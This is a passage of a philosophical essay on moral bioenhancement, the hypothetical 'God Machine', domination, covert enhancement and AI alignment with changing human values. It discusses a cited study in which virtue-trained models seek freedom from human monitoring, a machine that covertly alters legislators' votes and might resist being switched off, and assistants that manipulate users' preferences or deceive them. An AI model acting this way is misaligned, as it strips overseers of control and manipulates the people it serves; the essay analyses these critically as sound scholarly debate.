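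Unused power is also worrying for a practical reason that doesn't depend on Pettit's theory. Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, note that the longer a mechanism of repression exists, the more likely it is that someone will use it disastrously. If the chance were 1% each year, it would be about 63% over a century.

But people can also be dominated without a superintelligence. A woman with a violent husband may have to watch his moods all day. If the God Machine made it impossible for him to injure her badly, she could look him in the eye. Pettit wrote in 1997 that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could sustain the kind of republic he describes, though Luck allows that this may be just a figure of speech. A republican still has to compare domination by a machine with the domination it would end, and Sparrow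 says little about the latter.

Sparrow had already applied Pettit's theory to the God Machine in *Better living through chemistry*. The techniques that cancel a decision to murder could also control any other motive, so he concludes that the machine takes away people's freedom altogether, not only their freedom to fall. This objection applies to the machine as its inventors describe it, because its light signals can change mental states of any kind. It would not apply to a device that could do only one thing, such as a lock that stops a car from starting when the driver is drunk.

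### Luck's reply

Luck objects that the same argument would apply to God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's definition, on which God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Even if such a being never intervened in the world, it could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow it or meet it as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God does not exist. Luck expects this to trouble many people, including some who don't believe in God but wish they could.

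People who find the idea of God oppressive can accept the conclusion. Believers can point out that God is good by definition, whereas people would have to find out whether a machine was good, and might find out too late. The comparison therefore can't show that anyone should welcome a superintelligence, but it suggests that domination isn't always a decisive objection, since many people would welcome a ruler they knew to be perfectly good.

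Luck tries to establish this directly by describing two futures. In both, humanity builds a friendly superintelligence, uses it to transform itself and becomes extremely decadent. To protect their luxuries, people decide to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to having one. In one future, the machine cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or subjugates all other sentient life. In the other, the machine can, and it stops the attack.

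Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though the machine dominates people in it. He concludes that people should want to be "optimally free" rather than completely free, meaning as free as possible while something could still stop them for the right reasons.

Luck is surely right about which future is better. But the machine in his example protects others from an atrocity, so the example supports a power to stop people from doing grave harm, not a power to remake them for their own good. He thinks the value of interfering has to outweigh the freedom it takes away. He would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child a little too harshly.

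The example also assumes that the machine is right. In a third future, the aliens really are about to attack, the machine mistakes humanity's defence for aggression, and everyone on Earth dies. People would experience the same thing in the second and third futures until the machine stepped in, and they could not overrule it in either. Luck also leaves out a machine that can refuse to help but can't override anyone. If humanity needed its help to build the weapons, the machine could prevent humanity's attack by refusing, without needing power over anyone's choices.

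The two philosophers disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Sparrow accepts that people should agree to become a machine's pets in some circumstances, presumably if the alternative were extinction, for example. He insists only that they see this as a threat rather than a promise.

### Parents and children

Luck also compares the machine to a parent. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should be able to dominate their children, because removing this power would deprive children of adequate care and of intimacy with their parents. But she thinks parents should bring up their children with as little domination as good care allows.

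Luck compares humans to children only to show that domination is sometimes acceptable. He doesn't claim that humans are as immature as children, and he notes that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not, so dominating a child may be permissible when dominating an adult is not. The comparison supports his limited point, but it is less informative about a superintelligence, and not only because adults are less vulnerable. Parents' power shrinks as their children grow and is supposed to end. Teachers, neighbours and courts can also intervene if parents abuse it, but nobody is in a position to do that with a superintelligence.

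Gheaus's standard might even count against the God Machine. If domination should be kept to a minimum, a machine that predicts a murder and calls the police is better than one that changes the would-be murderer's decision, as long as it saves nearly as many people.

Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator, and he allows that building one may be very bad for other reasons. He argues that if building one is bad, the loss of freedom alone does not make it bad, as long as the machine would give people as much freedom as it rightly could.

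### Slavery or a social contract

Pettit's theory also helps with the dispute over whether accepting the God Machine would be like selling oneself into slavery, as Harris claims, or like entering a social contract, as Persson and Savulescu reply. Their reply depends on how many options people would keep.

But a slave with a kind master may also have many options, and on Pettit's view he is a slave because of what his master could do to him. Harris's comparison with slavery is therefore better than Persson and Savulescu allow if nobody controls the machine, though the comparison with a social contract is better if people do.

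Persson and Savulescu think that preventing grave crimes is worth some loss of freedom. Specker and colleagues cite a sceptic, Bronstein, who asks whether moral perfection is worth the loss of autonomy. The God Machine is meant only to prevent a few terrible crimes, so that question doesn't quite apply. But even people who would give up some freedom to prevent them might want a say in how the machine worked, and a way to reverse their decision.

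### An assembly that cannot change the list

Harris asks how anyone could regulate, challenge or even review the God Machine's operations, the way people can review the use of power in a liberal democracy. Persson and Savulescu answer that an elected assembly could review the machine regularly and decide which borderline acts it should prevent.

Persson and Savulescu want some acts, such as killing or torturing innocent people who don't consent, to stay on a blacklist "irrevocably", and other acts to stay permanently on a white list. If members of the assembly were about to remove an act from either list, the machine would interfere with their decision. Persson and Savulescu admit that this limits democracy, but reply that democracy is fallible and that Germany democratically elected Hitler in 1933.

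The white list would stop an assembly from using the machine against peaceful criticism of the government, for example, provided the list included such criticism. Many democracies also put some principles beyond the reach of an ordinary majority. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish the protection of human dignity. But a German politician can still propose such an amendment, argue for it and vote for it, and a court would then have to explain in public why it was void. Under the God Machine, the politician would change his mind, so no court would have to give that explanation.

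The example of Hitler is also a poor argument for secretly changing representatives' minds. His party never won a majority in a free election, and parliament gave him dictatorial powers after the authorities had kept every Communist member out of the vote. The episode shows that a democracy needs protection from people who intimidate its representatives.

The permanent lists would cause trouble even if everyone agreed with their purpose, because somebody has to interpret them. An assembly might want to let an air force shoot down a hijacked airliner before it hits a crowded stadium. The passengers are innocent and have not consented, so the blacklist would forbid the proposal. The machine would stop the members from approving it, even if they had thought about it more carefully than the people who wrote the list.

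Interference of this kind would also make the assembly's other votes hard to trust. In an assembly of 500, suppose 260 members favour a proposal and 240 oppose it. If the machine changes 11 minds, the proposal fails by 249 votes to 251, and the result looks like an ordinary close vote. Even if the machine interfered only with votes on the permanent lists, the members couldn't confirm that it wasn't also changing votes to protect its own budget, because members whose minds it had changed would believe the debate had persuaded them.

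The assembly's members could meet in a chamber that blocked the machine's signals. They could then review the machine without its influence, but they could also vote to change the permanent lists, a change Persson and Savulescu want to rule out. It is hard to see how the assembly could be reliably independent of a machine that reliably blocks some of its decisions.

It is also unclear whether the assembly could switch the machine off. Switching it off would make murder possible again, so the machine might treat the attempt as a change to the blacklist. If it did, people could never leave the arrangement, however badly it turned out. If it didn't, a majority could get around the lists by turning the machine off, so the lists would not be irrevocable.

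Pettit holds that a decision is not arbitrary if people can contest it more or less effectively when it fails to serve their interests. By this standard, the assembly would reduce the machine's domination over borderline acts if its votes were genuine, but it would do nothing about the permanent lists. Rakić and Ćirković call the God Machine a "police machine" and argue that even a democratic government would be repressive if it ran the machine, because it would prescribe what people may will.

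### Machines that take orders

An assembly can control a machine only if the machine accepts its instructions. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, tested how different kinds of moral training affect this acceptance. They trained language models on answers that the same model or another had criticised and rewritten to fit a set of principles. One set described a virtuous agent who pursues excellence, honesty and justice. Another described a subordinate agent who accepts human authority and an assigned role. A third contained general principles about being helpful and harmless.

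As the training in virtue increased, the models more often endorsed and displayed behaviour that would be dangerous in a superintelligence, such as seeking freedom from human monitoring and refusing to back down. The subordinate models did this least, but people could more easily get them to help with harmful tasks such as spreading misinformation or making weapons.

The researchers' definition of virtue also requires autonomy and a sense of one's own dignity, which partly explains why a model trained on it resisted control. A machine that cared about others but lacked this sense of dignity might accept oversight more readily. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can have good values without being obedient, which supports Sparrow's claim that a machine's freedom is in tension with people's freedom.

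An obedient machine also passes its power to whoever gives the orders, which brings back the question of whom to trust. In *Better living through chemistry*, Sparrow argues that governments should not have a technology for altering motives until there are much stronger democratic institutions, international regulation and citizens who are educated and respect one another's rights. Without these, rulers could use it to make people docile, or could claim to be morally enhanced themselves and therefore fit to rule. But he thinks a society with all of these would probably not need moral enhancement.

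This argument is strong against proposals to use drugs to prevent war or climate change, since better institutions might deal with both. It is weaker against the danger that worries Persson and Savulescu most, because even a well-governed country might contain one person who wants to release a deadly virus.

### Offered, required or hidden

A state or company could offer moral enhancement to people who want it, a state could require it, or someone could give it to people in secret. People might also choose to connect to the God Machine.

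| Method | Who controls it | Who can leave | What happens to the people most likely to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered | Each person decides for himself or herself | Anyone, if the treatment is reversible | They probably decline |
| Required | The state, which voters may be able to replace | Nobody, unless they break the law | They receive it or face penalties, though some evade it |
| Hidden | A small group that the public doesn't know about | Nobody, because nobody knows there is anything to leave | They receive it unknowingly, unless the delivery misses them |
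| Voluntary connection to the God Machine | Each person at first, then whoever runs the machine | It depends on the terms | They probably never connect |

Rakić and Ćirković want enhancement to be voluntary. They consider freedom an essential part of being human, so they think taking it away already does some of the harm that compulsory enhancement is supposed to prevent. They see three broad futures for humanity: extinction, totalitarian rule, and a world of morally enhanced "post-persons", who would have better moral judgement than people today and would act on it. They hope people will avoid the first two by choosing enhancement for themselves.

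Consent answers Sparrow's worry about domination, which he largely doesn't extend to people who enhance themselves. Some critics think consent isn't enough. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* argues that even a willing patient becomes a "passive recipient" of the change, though this is less true of a patient who has thought hard about taking a drug and can stop.

The bigger problem with voluntary enhancement is that the most dangerous people are unlikely to volunteer. Rakić and Ćirković themselves warn of new pathogens from "basement labs" and say that reducing this danger seems impossible without far more surveillance. Voluntary enhancement would help more with climate change, which depends on how most people behave, than with terrorism, which depends on a few. Rakić and Ćirković claim only that voluntary enhancement might significantly lower the risks.

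Although they respect choice, they argue that post-persons would make better moral judgements than ordinary people, who would therefore have a duty to accept those judgements, even a judgement that wiping out ordinary people was justified. This duty doesn't follow, because someone who judges better in general can still be wrong about a particular case. It would also leave people who declined enhancement at the mercy of those who accepted it.

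In 2008, Persson and Savulescu proposed making moral enhancement obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water", to address the problem of relying on volunteers. Rakić and Ćirković note that Persson and Savulescu have since avoided taking a firm position on compulsion.

Their two comparisons, schooling and fluoridation, are quite different. Parents know what schools teach and can argue about it, and pupils eventually leave. Fluoride reaches everyone who drinks the water, and avoiding it takes some effort. A compulsory programme that resembled schooling would be easier to contest than one that resembled fluoridation, but also easier to evade. The school-like programme would at least reveal who had refused, and the police could watch those people, although most would probably be harmless objectors.

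Parker Crutchfield thinks compulsory enhancement should be secret. In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*, he argues that if enhancement is safe, effective and necessary to prevent ultimate harm, it is a public health measure like vaccination. He compares an open programme with a hidden one, in which doctors might add the treatment to childhood vaccines without telling the parents, or someone might put it in the water supply or the ventilation of public buildings. Only a few people would know, and they need not work for a government.

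Crutchfield gives several reasons for secrecy. A secret treatment would prevent catastrophe more reliably because nobody would refuse it. The state would not have to fine or imprison objectors, and rich people could not buy their way out. People would also more easily accept their new motives as their own if they didn't know where the motives came from. He concedes that an open programme is more transparent, and that if people discovered a hidden one, the loss of trust could destabilise society. He still compares the deception to a white lie, given what is at stake.

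Crutchfield's 2019 argument is conditional, and he says it "cuts both ways", so someone who finds secret enhancement unacceptable can conclude that enhancement should not be compulsory at all. But in *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (2021), he argues that enhancement should be both compulsory and covert.

Austin-Eames (2023), in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?*, replies that hiding an intrusion only deludes people into thinking they have more liberty. Under an open programme, people can accept the treatment or refuse it and face the penalty, a choice they lose if the programme is hidden. He does not claim that an open programme is better overall, because nobody knows how much more likely a catastrophe would be if some people refused.

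He illustrates this with an imaginary scheme that disguises Covid-19 vaccines as flu vaccines. About 3% of people in the UK refused the Covid-19 vaccine in the summer of 2021, and he doubts that reaching them would have justified the deception. The comparison is less convincing for moral enhancement, because a vaccination campaign can succeed if 3% refuse, while a programme to prevent catastrophe might fail because of a single person among them.

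*It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019) is Crutchfield's reply to Alexander Zambrano, who objected that a hidden programme undermines autonomy more than an open one. Zambrano thinks people in an open programme could at least reject their new values. Crutchfield answers that the treatment would then be useless. Austin-Eames doubts that people could reject such values. If a woman learned that someone had caused her desire to help her family, she would probably still want to help them.

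Secrecy might also be hard to keep. If 2,000 people knew about the programme and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing it in any year, the chance that it would come out within ten years would be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^(2,000 × 10) ≈ 86%.

If only 20 people knew, the chance of a leak would be about 2%, but 20 people could hardly treat the world's population without a superintelligence's help. A superintelligence could perhaps do it alone and never tell anyone.

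On Pettit's theory, hidden enhancement is the worst of the three methods. Crutchfield argues that any inequality between the people who run the programme and those who receive it comes from compulsion, not secrecy. But secrecy prevents voters from removing officials who run the programme badly, whom they could remove if it were open.

### Choosing to be connected

Voluntary connection to the God Machine seems to preserve consent while still making some murders impossible. A man who fears his own temper might ask the machine to stop him from ever killing anyone, much as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Sparrow accepts that people may bind themselves in this way within limits, but he says that at worst it is the tyranny of an earlier self over a later one.

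The machine in the story could not let people choose whether to be altered, because scientists have to alter their genes before birth. Parents or the state would decide for them. A voluntary version would need a way to alter adults, or at least a way for adults to switch off changes made to them as embryos.

Much would then depend on how quickly people could disconnect. If they could do so at once, the machine would stop only those who became violent too quickly to think of disconnecting. If they had to wait 30 days, it would stop the man outside the bar, whose rage would pass long before then, but not a nephew who planned to poison his uncle next spring. If they could never disconnect, the machine would stop both men, but Harris's comparison with selling oneself into slavery would fit well. Ulysses took a much smaller risk, because his crew untied him once the ship had passed the island.

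People who never connected would remain as dangerous as before. If 95% of eight billion people joined, 400 million would stay outside, far too many for the police to watch. Others might pressure them to join. Employers, landlords and prospective spouses could ask for proof of connection. Someone who stayed out on principle might then lose as much by refusing as he would if the law required him to connect.

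## By whose values an improvement would be judged

Even if everyone connected to the machine willingly, someone would have to decide which changes it should count as improvements. Suppose Nora, a mother of two, loves her own children far more than anyone else's. The machine could make her care about strangers' children nearly as much. She would still feed and house her own, but would give away most of what she now spends on their lessons and holidays, and the money would keep several children abroad alive.

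Whether this would make Nora a better person depends on the standard the machine uses. It could go by the truth about morality, if there is such a thing, or work out what Nora would want if she knew more and had thought for longer. It could also ask what she wants today, or predict what she would think of the change afterward. These standards might give different answers even if the machine understood Nora perfectly.

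### Moral truth

A machine that knew what was right could compare Nora's motives before and after the change without consulting anyone. But Sparrow argues in *Better living through chemistry* that calling a drug's effects "moral enhancement" already assumes a contested account of morality. If acting morally mostly means bringing about good results, anything that makes people behave better is an enhancement. A stiff whisky can give a timid man the courage to break up a fight, and ecstasy makes people feel compassion, so on this account both drugs sometimes make people more moral, which Sparrow finds hard to believe.

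Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant hold that people act morally only if they act for reasons they recognise and accept, and would act differently if those reasons were absent. A man on ecstasy who helps a fallen stranger to her feet fails this test if he would have rushed to help her even if she had not fallen. The drug could even make him behave worse when morality requires him to follow an abstract principle or to put distant people ahead of those in the room.

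These theories can also lead to different judgements of Nora. She improves as soon as more children survive, if results are what count. Someone who regards a parent's special love as a virtue might say that she has lost part of her goodness. Sparrow points out that anyone running a real programme of moral enhancement would have to decide how to weigh altruism, a sense of justice and freedom from bias against one another. A government that ran such a programme would be promoting a particular ideal of character. Even if most voters shared the ideal, the government would be imposing it on the rest.

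A superintelligence might settle these disputes, but people would still have trouble telling its discoveries from its mistakes. In Harris's example, a machine blinds all future children to keep them from temptation. Harris compares this to genital cutting, which people have practised on women for centuries, often in the name of a god. The machine would presumably be as confident as one that had found a real moral truth. A real but surprising moral truth might also horrify everyone, and people would have only their present values to judge it by.

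Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, doubts that any values have authority over people regardless of what they care about. He discusses the writer Ted Chu, who thinks humanity's purpose is to create "cosmic beings" that will continue evolution across the universe, and values peace and happiness only as steps towards that. Blackford asks why anyone should adopt such a goal if it serves nothing they already value. A believer in moral truth can reply that a slave owner might have asked the same about equality. This is a good reply, since a moral demand may apply even to people unmoved by it. But it doesn't help engineers, who can't put a moral truth into a machine until they know what it is, or at least how the machine should look for it.

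### What people would want if they knew more

The machine could judge an improvement by people's own wishes, corrected for ignorance and haste. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred has decided on box A but his "volition" is for box B, which he would choose if he knew the facts.

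Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should start by applying this idea to the whole of humanity. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had spent longer growing up together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. He called the result humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.

In a harder example, Fred has decided to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The machine examines Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted Steve dead. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

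This comes close to an argument for changing Fred. If he wishes he hated nobody, a machine that removed his hatred would apparently give him what he wants. But people can want to become kinder without wanting a machine to make them kinder overnight. The example also depends on Fred's ideal being better than his impulse. If he were ashamed of his soft heart and wished he could be ruthless, making him more the person he wished he was would make him worse. Yudkowsky hoped that extrapolation would bring out the best in human nature, but admitted that he was not sure it would.

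He offered three rough measures of how much to trust an extrapolation. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Fred would accept at once that he wants box B, might need years of education to accept some other conclusions, and would find the most distant ones incomprehensible. "Spread" is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, and "muddle" is how much it contradicts itself. The higher these are, the less the machine should act on the wish, especially if the wish is for a particular change rather than to prevent something.

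Yudkowsky illustrates the difference by supposing an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying existing cheesecake. By this rule, the machine should not remake Nora on the grounds that a distant, wiser Nora would approve, but it might warn her if that wiser Nora would bitterly regret something she was about to do.

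This is a sensible safeguard, but Yudkowsky loosened it in the same essay. He worried that rules demanding wide agreement would also make a bad first design hard to replace, and he decided that the machine should start with them only if they didn't. He wrote that a helpful friend should not go beyond what Fred would readily agree to, because humans predict one another badly and are too fond of meddling for other people's good. He did not apply this limit to a superintelligence, which he thought would need different precautions. A superintelligence might well predict better and meddle less, but Fred could not easily check whether it did.

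Critics have mostly doubted that people's wishes would converge. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) discusses a story in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist accept each other's arguments and discover that they shared a single extrapolated volition all along. The paper argues that this way of thinking is unhelpful because people actually have the detailed, particular morality of their own culture. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which proposes that AI should actively help people flourish, also does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint.

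Yudkowsky's machine is supposed to leave options open where people's wishes diverge, and to shut down safely if humanity's volition is too chaotic to extrapolate. Disagreement would therefore make it less useful but not tyrannical. The machine could still act without unanimity. By Yudkowsky's account, a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Fanatics tend to have strong, clear preferences, so they might outweigh a majority unless extrapolation made them less fanatical.

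Extrapolation could also undermine people's trust in the machine. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) observes that such a machine would deceive people if it concluded that an idealised humanity would endorse some benevolent deception. Secret moral enhancement is an obvious example of such a deception. The paper would make honesty a fixed requirement that no extrapolated wish could override. That would rule out the deception, but only because the designers had decided in advance that some conclusions were unacceptable.

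### Who chooses the starting point

Gloor thinks designers cannot avoid such decisions. He is replying to Metzinger's story of a machine that concludes, out of compassion, that people should stop having children. He argues that "ethics" is too vague to give a machine as a problem to solve, so its makers would first have to say what they meant by the word. They could teach it from examples instead, but then someone would have to choose and label the examples.

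The makers could also tell the machine to learn from what people want, but Gloor sees a further choice between inferring those wants from behaviour and extrapolating them. If the machine relies on behaviour, it can never conclude that people are biased, because whatever they do counts as what they want. Nora buys her children piano lessons, so by this method she values the lessons more than a stranger's life. If the machine extrapolates, it has to resolve conflicts among her values. Nora believes that all children matter equally, but she would save her own from a fire first. She could become consistent by giving up the belief or by weakening the attachment, and her existing values may not determine which. Likewise, Metzinger's machine reaches its grim result only if its makers have allowed it to treat people's wish to live as a bias.

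Yudkowsky had conceded part of this in 2004. The programmers choose where the process starts, he wrote, and different starting points might lead to different final definitions of what people want, each correct by its own standards. He hoped a machine could survey the possibilities and find one that stood out as best. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he adds that good designers would have a machine look for the most coherent overlap among all of humanity's considered views, rather than give it their own values directly. This would prevent a programmer from writing in his own politics, but he would still have to decide what counts as a considered view.

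The choice is more worrying if the designers are morally flawed. Andersson, in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work*, argues that if people are too flawed to deal with the dangers they face, their flaws will also affect the policies they write for moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu had acknowledged this bootstrapping problem. Enhancing the policymakers first would not solve it, since someone flawed would have to supervise that too. If people are good enough to manage the project well, they may not need moral enhancement.

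A reader replied that moral education has the same problem, because parents and teachers are flawed, yet few people conclude that it is pointless. He also suggested that most people may judge well most of the time and fail only occasionally, though sometimes catastrophically. They could then guard against their failures while their judgement is good, as a man can hand over his car keys before he starts drinking. Andersson answered that racism, for example, is hardly an occasional lapse. He also thought moral education was less risky, because people can discuss it as it goes along, whereas an enhancement seems to arrive already finished.

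The reader's argument works well for failures that people recognise, such as losing their temper, but not for a mistake that all the designers share, because they would build it into the machine without noticing. Designers may also have their own interests. Another reader of Andersson's post pointed out that an employer looking for "moral" workers may really want loyal ones, and a government may want citizens with the right ideology.

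Gloor asks whether people should veto some outcomes before the machine starts. If it reached a conclusion that most people found abhorrent, and could not persuade them by honest argument, they would have to choose between trusting how they had set it up and trusting their revulsion. A veto would protect Nora from a machine that wanted to abolish parental love. But people in the past would have vetoed many changes that their descendants regard as progress, and a veto now would protect today's errors in the same way. Gloor wants the machine to be able to reach surprising moral conclusions, without every conclusion it reaches counting as progress. He favours a compromise among people's values with the broadest possible support. This would probably rule out Metzinger's first scenario but might allow the second, in which technology abolishes suffering.

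### Before and after

It might seem simpler to let Nora judge for herself. But the change would alter her values, so her answer depends on when the machine asks. Suppose she would score the two lives as follows:

| | Her life as it is | Her life after the change |
|---|---|---|
| By her present values | 6 | 4 |
| By the values she would have afterwards | 3 | 9 |

Today's Nora is glad that the change would save lives, but thinks her own children would lose too much by it. After the change, she would love her new life and think her old one selfish. A machine would leave her alone if it went by her present values and change her if it went by her later ones. Requiring both sets of values to agree would not settle the choice, because neither life is better by both.

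Blackford would judge an enhancement by people's present values. He argues that radical enhancement changes the standards by which people later judge it, and that they plausibly have to choose by the desires and values they have now. He adds that most people's present values include some openness to change. A student may go to university partly because she expects to come back with different tastes. If becoming more generous was worth 3 points to Nora, the changed life would score 7, and she would favour it by her present values.

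Blackford thinks this openness deals with most everyday choices but not entirely with changes as dramatic as radical enhancement. He sees some reason to proceed in small steps. Small steps would let Nora stop if she disliked where she was going, but each step would also shift the values she used to judge the next. She might approve of ten steps in a row and end up with a life she would have rejected at the start.

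Judging an improvement only by people's present values also has a drawback. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites the philosopher L. A. Paul's argument that some experiences transform both what people know and who they are. People often change their values through such experiences, so a machine that held them to their current values might cut them off from an important kind of growth. The paper also describes Richard Pettigrew's compromise, under which a person would choose by a weighted combination of her past, present and future values.

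Leaving out Nora's past, let p be the weight on her present values and 1 − p the weight on her later ones. Her life as it is then scores

6p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 3p,

and her life after the change scores

4p + 9(1 − p) = 9 − 5p.

The two are equal when p is 0.75, so the machine should leave her alone only if her present values get more than three-quarters of the weight.

This assumes that a 9 from the later Nora means as much as a 9 from the present one. If the later Nora is simply more effusive, and the machine halves her scores to correct for that, the threshold falls to 0.6. A powerful machine could also exploit the formula, because it decides which later Nora will exist. If it produced one who rated her new life at 90, the present Nora's values would need almost 98% of the weight to outweigh hers.

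### Changing wants instead of meeting them

A machine that aims to satisfy people always has a reason to change what satisfies them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothes her worries about her health because it has learned that this satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content, although she would have been horrified at the start to learn that this would happen.

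Carroll and colleagues model a machine whose actions can change a person's values as well as the world around her. They call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best by every set of values the person could come to have. Alice's and Nora's situations are both ambiguous in this sense.

One natural way to score the machine is to add up how satisfied the person is at each moment, by the values she has at that moment. Suppose Nora's scores are yearly, and that going through the change would cost her 20 points of distress. Over T years, her satisfaction is 6T if the machine leaves her alone and 9T − 20 if it changes her. The change comes out ahead once

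9T − 20 > 6T,

which is after about seven years. If Nora has forty years to live, the machine gains 100 points by changing her.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple case with two possible sets of values and a one-way change between them. If a person can be more satisfied on average after the change than she could ever be without it, a machine that plans far enough ahead will always bring it about. A one-time loss makes no difference in the long run, however much she dreads it. The theorem applies to any values that are easier to satisfy, whether better or worse than the old ones.

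Their example of a change for the worse is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores +100. After three, the total is

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100,

and it keeps growing. The machine therefore has a reason to convert him.

Wants can also be hard to satisfy. It might be easier for a machine to make Nora proud of whatever her children achieved than to help them do well, just as it was easier to remove the novelist's ambition than to fulfil it.

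Making the machine short-sighted isn't a reliable remedy either. It would not convert Bob if it planned only one step ahead, but Carroll and colleagues show that it might then give people clickbait, which pleases them now but later makes them lose trust in the machine.

Judging everything by the values people start with is not enough either. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the machine learns his values, it will keep him believing, and if he stops anyway, it will try to change him back. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. His assistant gets him to become one. He hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have wanted it to.

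Judging an improvement by the values people end up with gives the machine even more freedom. It can ignore every objection Nora makes along the way, as long as she is pleased at the end.

### Rules that require agreement

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of scoring the machine and found that each either encouraged undesirable influence or made the machine too cautious to be useful. They group coherent extrapolated volition with approaches that pick one set of values as correct. These approaches may work well if the designers choose good values, but deciding which values are good is a moral judgment.

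One of the rules they devised themselves, the cautious one, lets the machine act only if every version of the person that it could bring about would think the result at least as good as if it had done nothing. Nora's change fails because her present self scores it 4 and doing nothing 6. The later Nora would score doing nothing 3 and the change 9, but doing nothing passes automatically because it is always at least as good as itself. The rule therefore leaves Nora as she is, even though her two selves still disagree.

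That may be the right way to break it, but it depends on what counts as doing nothing. If doctors had given Nora the treatment when she was a baby, doing nothing would mean leaving her impartial, and the rule would stop the machine from restoring her special love for her children. The rule also becomes stricter as the machine becomes more powerful. A machine that could turn Nora into anyone could turn her into someone who prized toothache, and that version of Nora would object to the machine giving her a painkiller.

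Carroll and colleagues also show that one cannot distinguish good influence from bad by the numbers alone. If every figure in Bob's case stayed the same but the conspiracy theories were replaced with opera, which he hates at first and comes to love, many people would think the machine had benefited him. How he changed is part of what matters, and the scores do not measure it.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of how people's moral preferences shift over time, argues that an AI should ideally follow a change that reflects better-formed preferences, but perhaps not one that happened because people stopped considering all the information in front of them. By this test, Nora's new values would have a stronger claim to be followed if she reached them through months of argument than if she woke up with them. The test would be harder to apply if a superintelligence could argue anyone into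 anything, because Nora might deliberate at length and still adopt the values it wanted her to have.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, consider the agreement rule so cautious that it would often recommend doing nothing. They point out that all technology shapes what people want, and they would limit the machine's influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They propose five constraints:

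- It should not set people's short-term wants against their deeper values.
- The person should endorse the outcome at the end.
- The machine should not move her preferences too far or too fast, compared with how they would have developed under some other policy.
- It should not add to the factual errors on which her preferences rest.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

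The change to Nora would easily pass the endorsement test, because Kanwal and Tran apply it to the values she has at the end. But the limit on influence might protect her. At each step, the machine measures how far her preferences are from where they would otherwise have been, and the sum of these distances must stay within a budget. If the budget is 20 units, a lasting shift of 2 units would use it up in ten steps, while a shift of the same size that wore off after five steps would use only half. The budget therefore restrains lasting changes most, including improvements.

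Kanwal and Tran accept that a comparison with no intervention is a bad guide when someone's existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence, where the machine may need to intervene. But discrimination and violence are what moral enhancement is supposed to reduce. In those cases the designers have to decide which changes are improvements, and Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their framework doesn't provide a way to make that decision.

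### Value lock-in

If the designers decide wrongly, people may be unable to correct the mistake. Value lock-in occurs when one set of values governs the future and nobody can revise it. Tomašev and colleagues model a mild form of it in a population where everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant estimates its user's values, updates that estimate gradually and pulls the user towards it. Meanwhile, people slowly adjust their values to changing circumstances.

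Their equations give a simple result if one leaves out random variation and the influence of other people. Let d be how fast circumstances change, w how readily people learn from them, a the strength of the assistant's pull and u the rate at which it updates its picture. People's values then trail behind their circumstances by

(d ÷ w) × (1 + a ÷ u).

With d = 0.01 and w = 0.1, the gap is 0.1 if the assistant has no influence. With a pull of 0.2 and an update rate of 0.05, the gap is 0.5, five times as large. Updating ten times faster would reduce it to 0.14. If the assistant never updated, people would adjust to only a third of each change in their circumstances, and the gap would grow without limit.

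In the model, people rely on an assistant as long as its picture of their values matches the values they hold, so they might not notice when both no longer fit their circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". They assume that values do well when they fit people's circumstances, but they don't claim that fitting in is morally right, since resisting one's society is sometimes a duty. The mathematics also applies to a moral enhancer with a fixed ideal of character, which would pull people towards that ideal just as an assistant that never updates pulls them towards their past values.

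Yudkowsky wanted his machine to be able to correct such mistakes. It would change course if people objected, or if it predicted that they would object later: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." This is a good safeguard as long as the machine doesn't change the values that would lead people to object. If it alters those values so that people approve of what it has done, it won't predict any objections.

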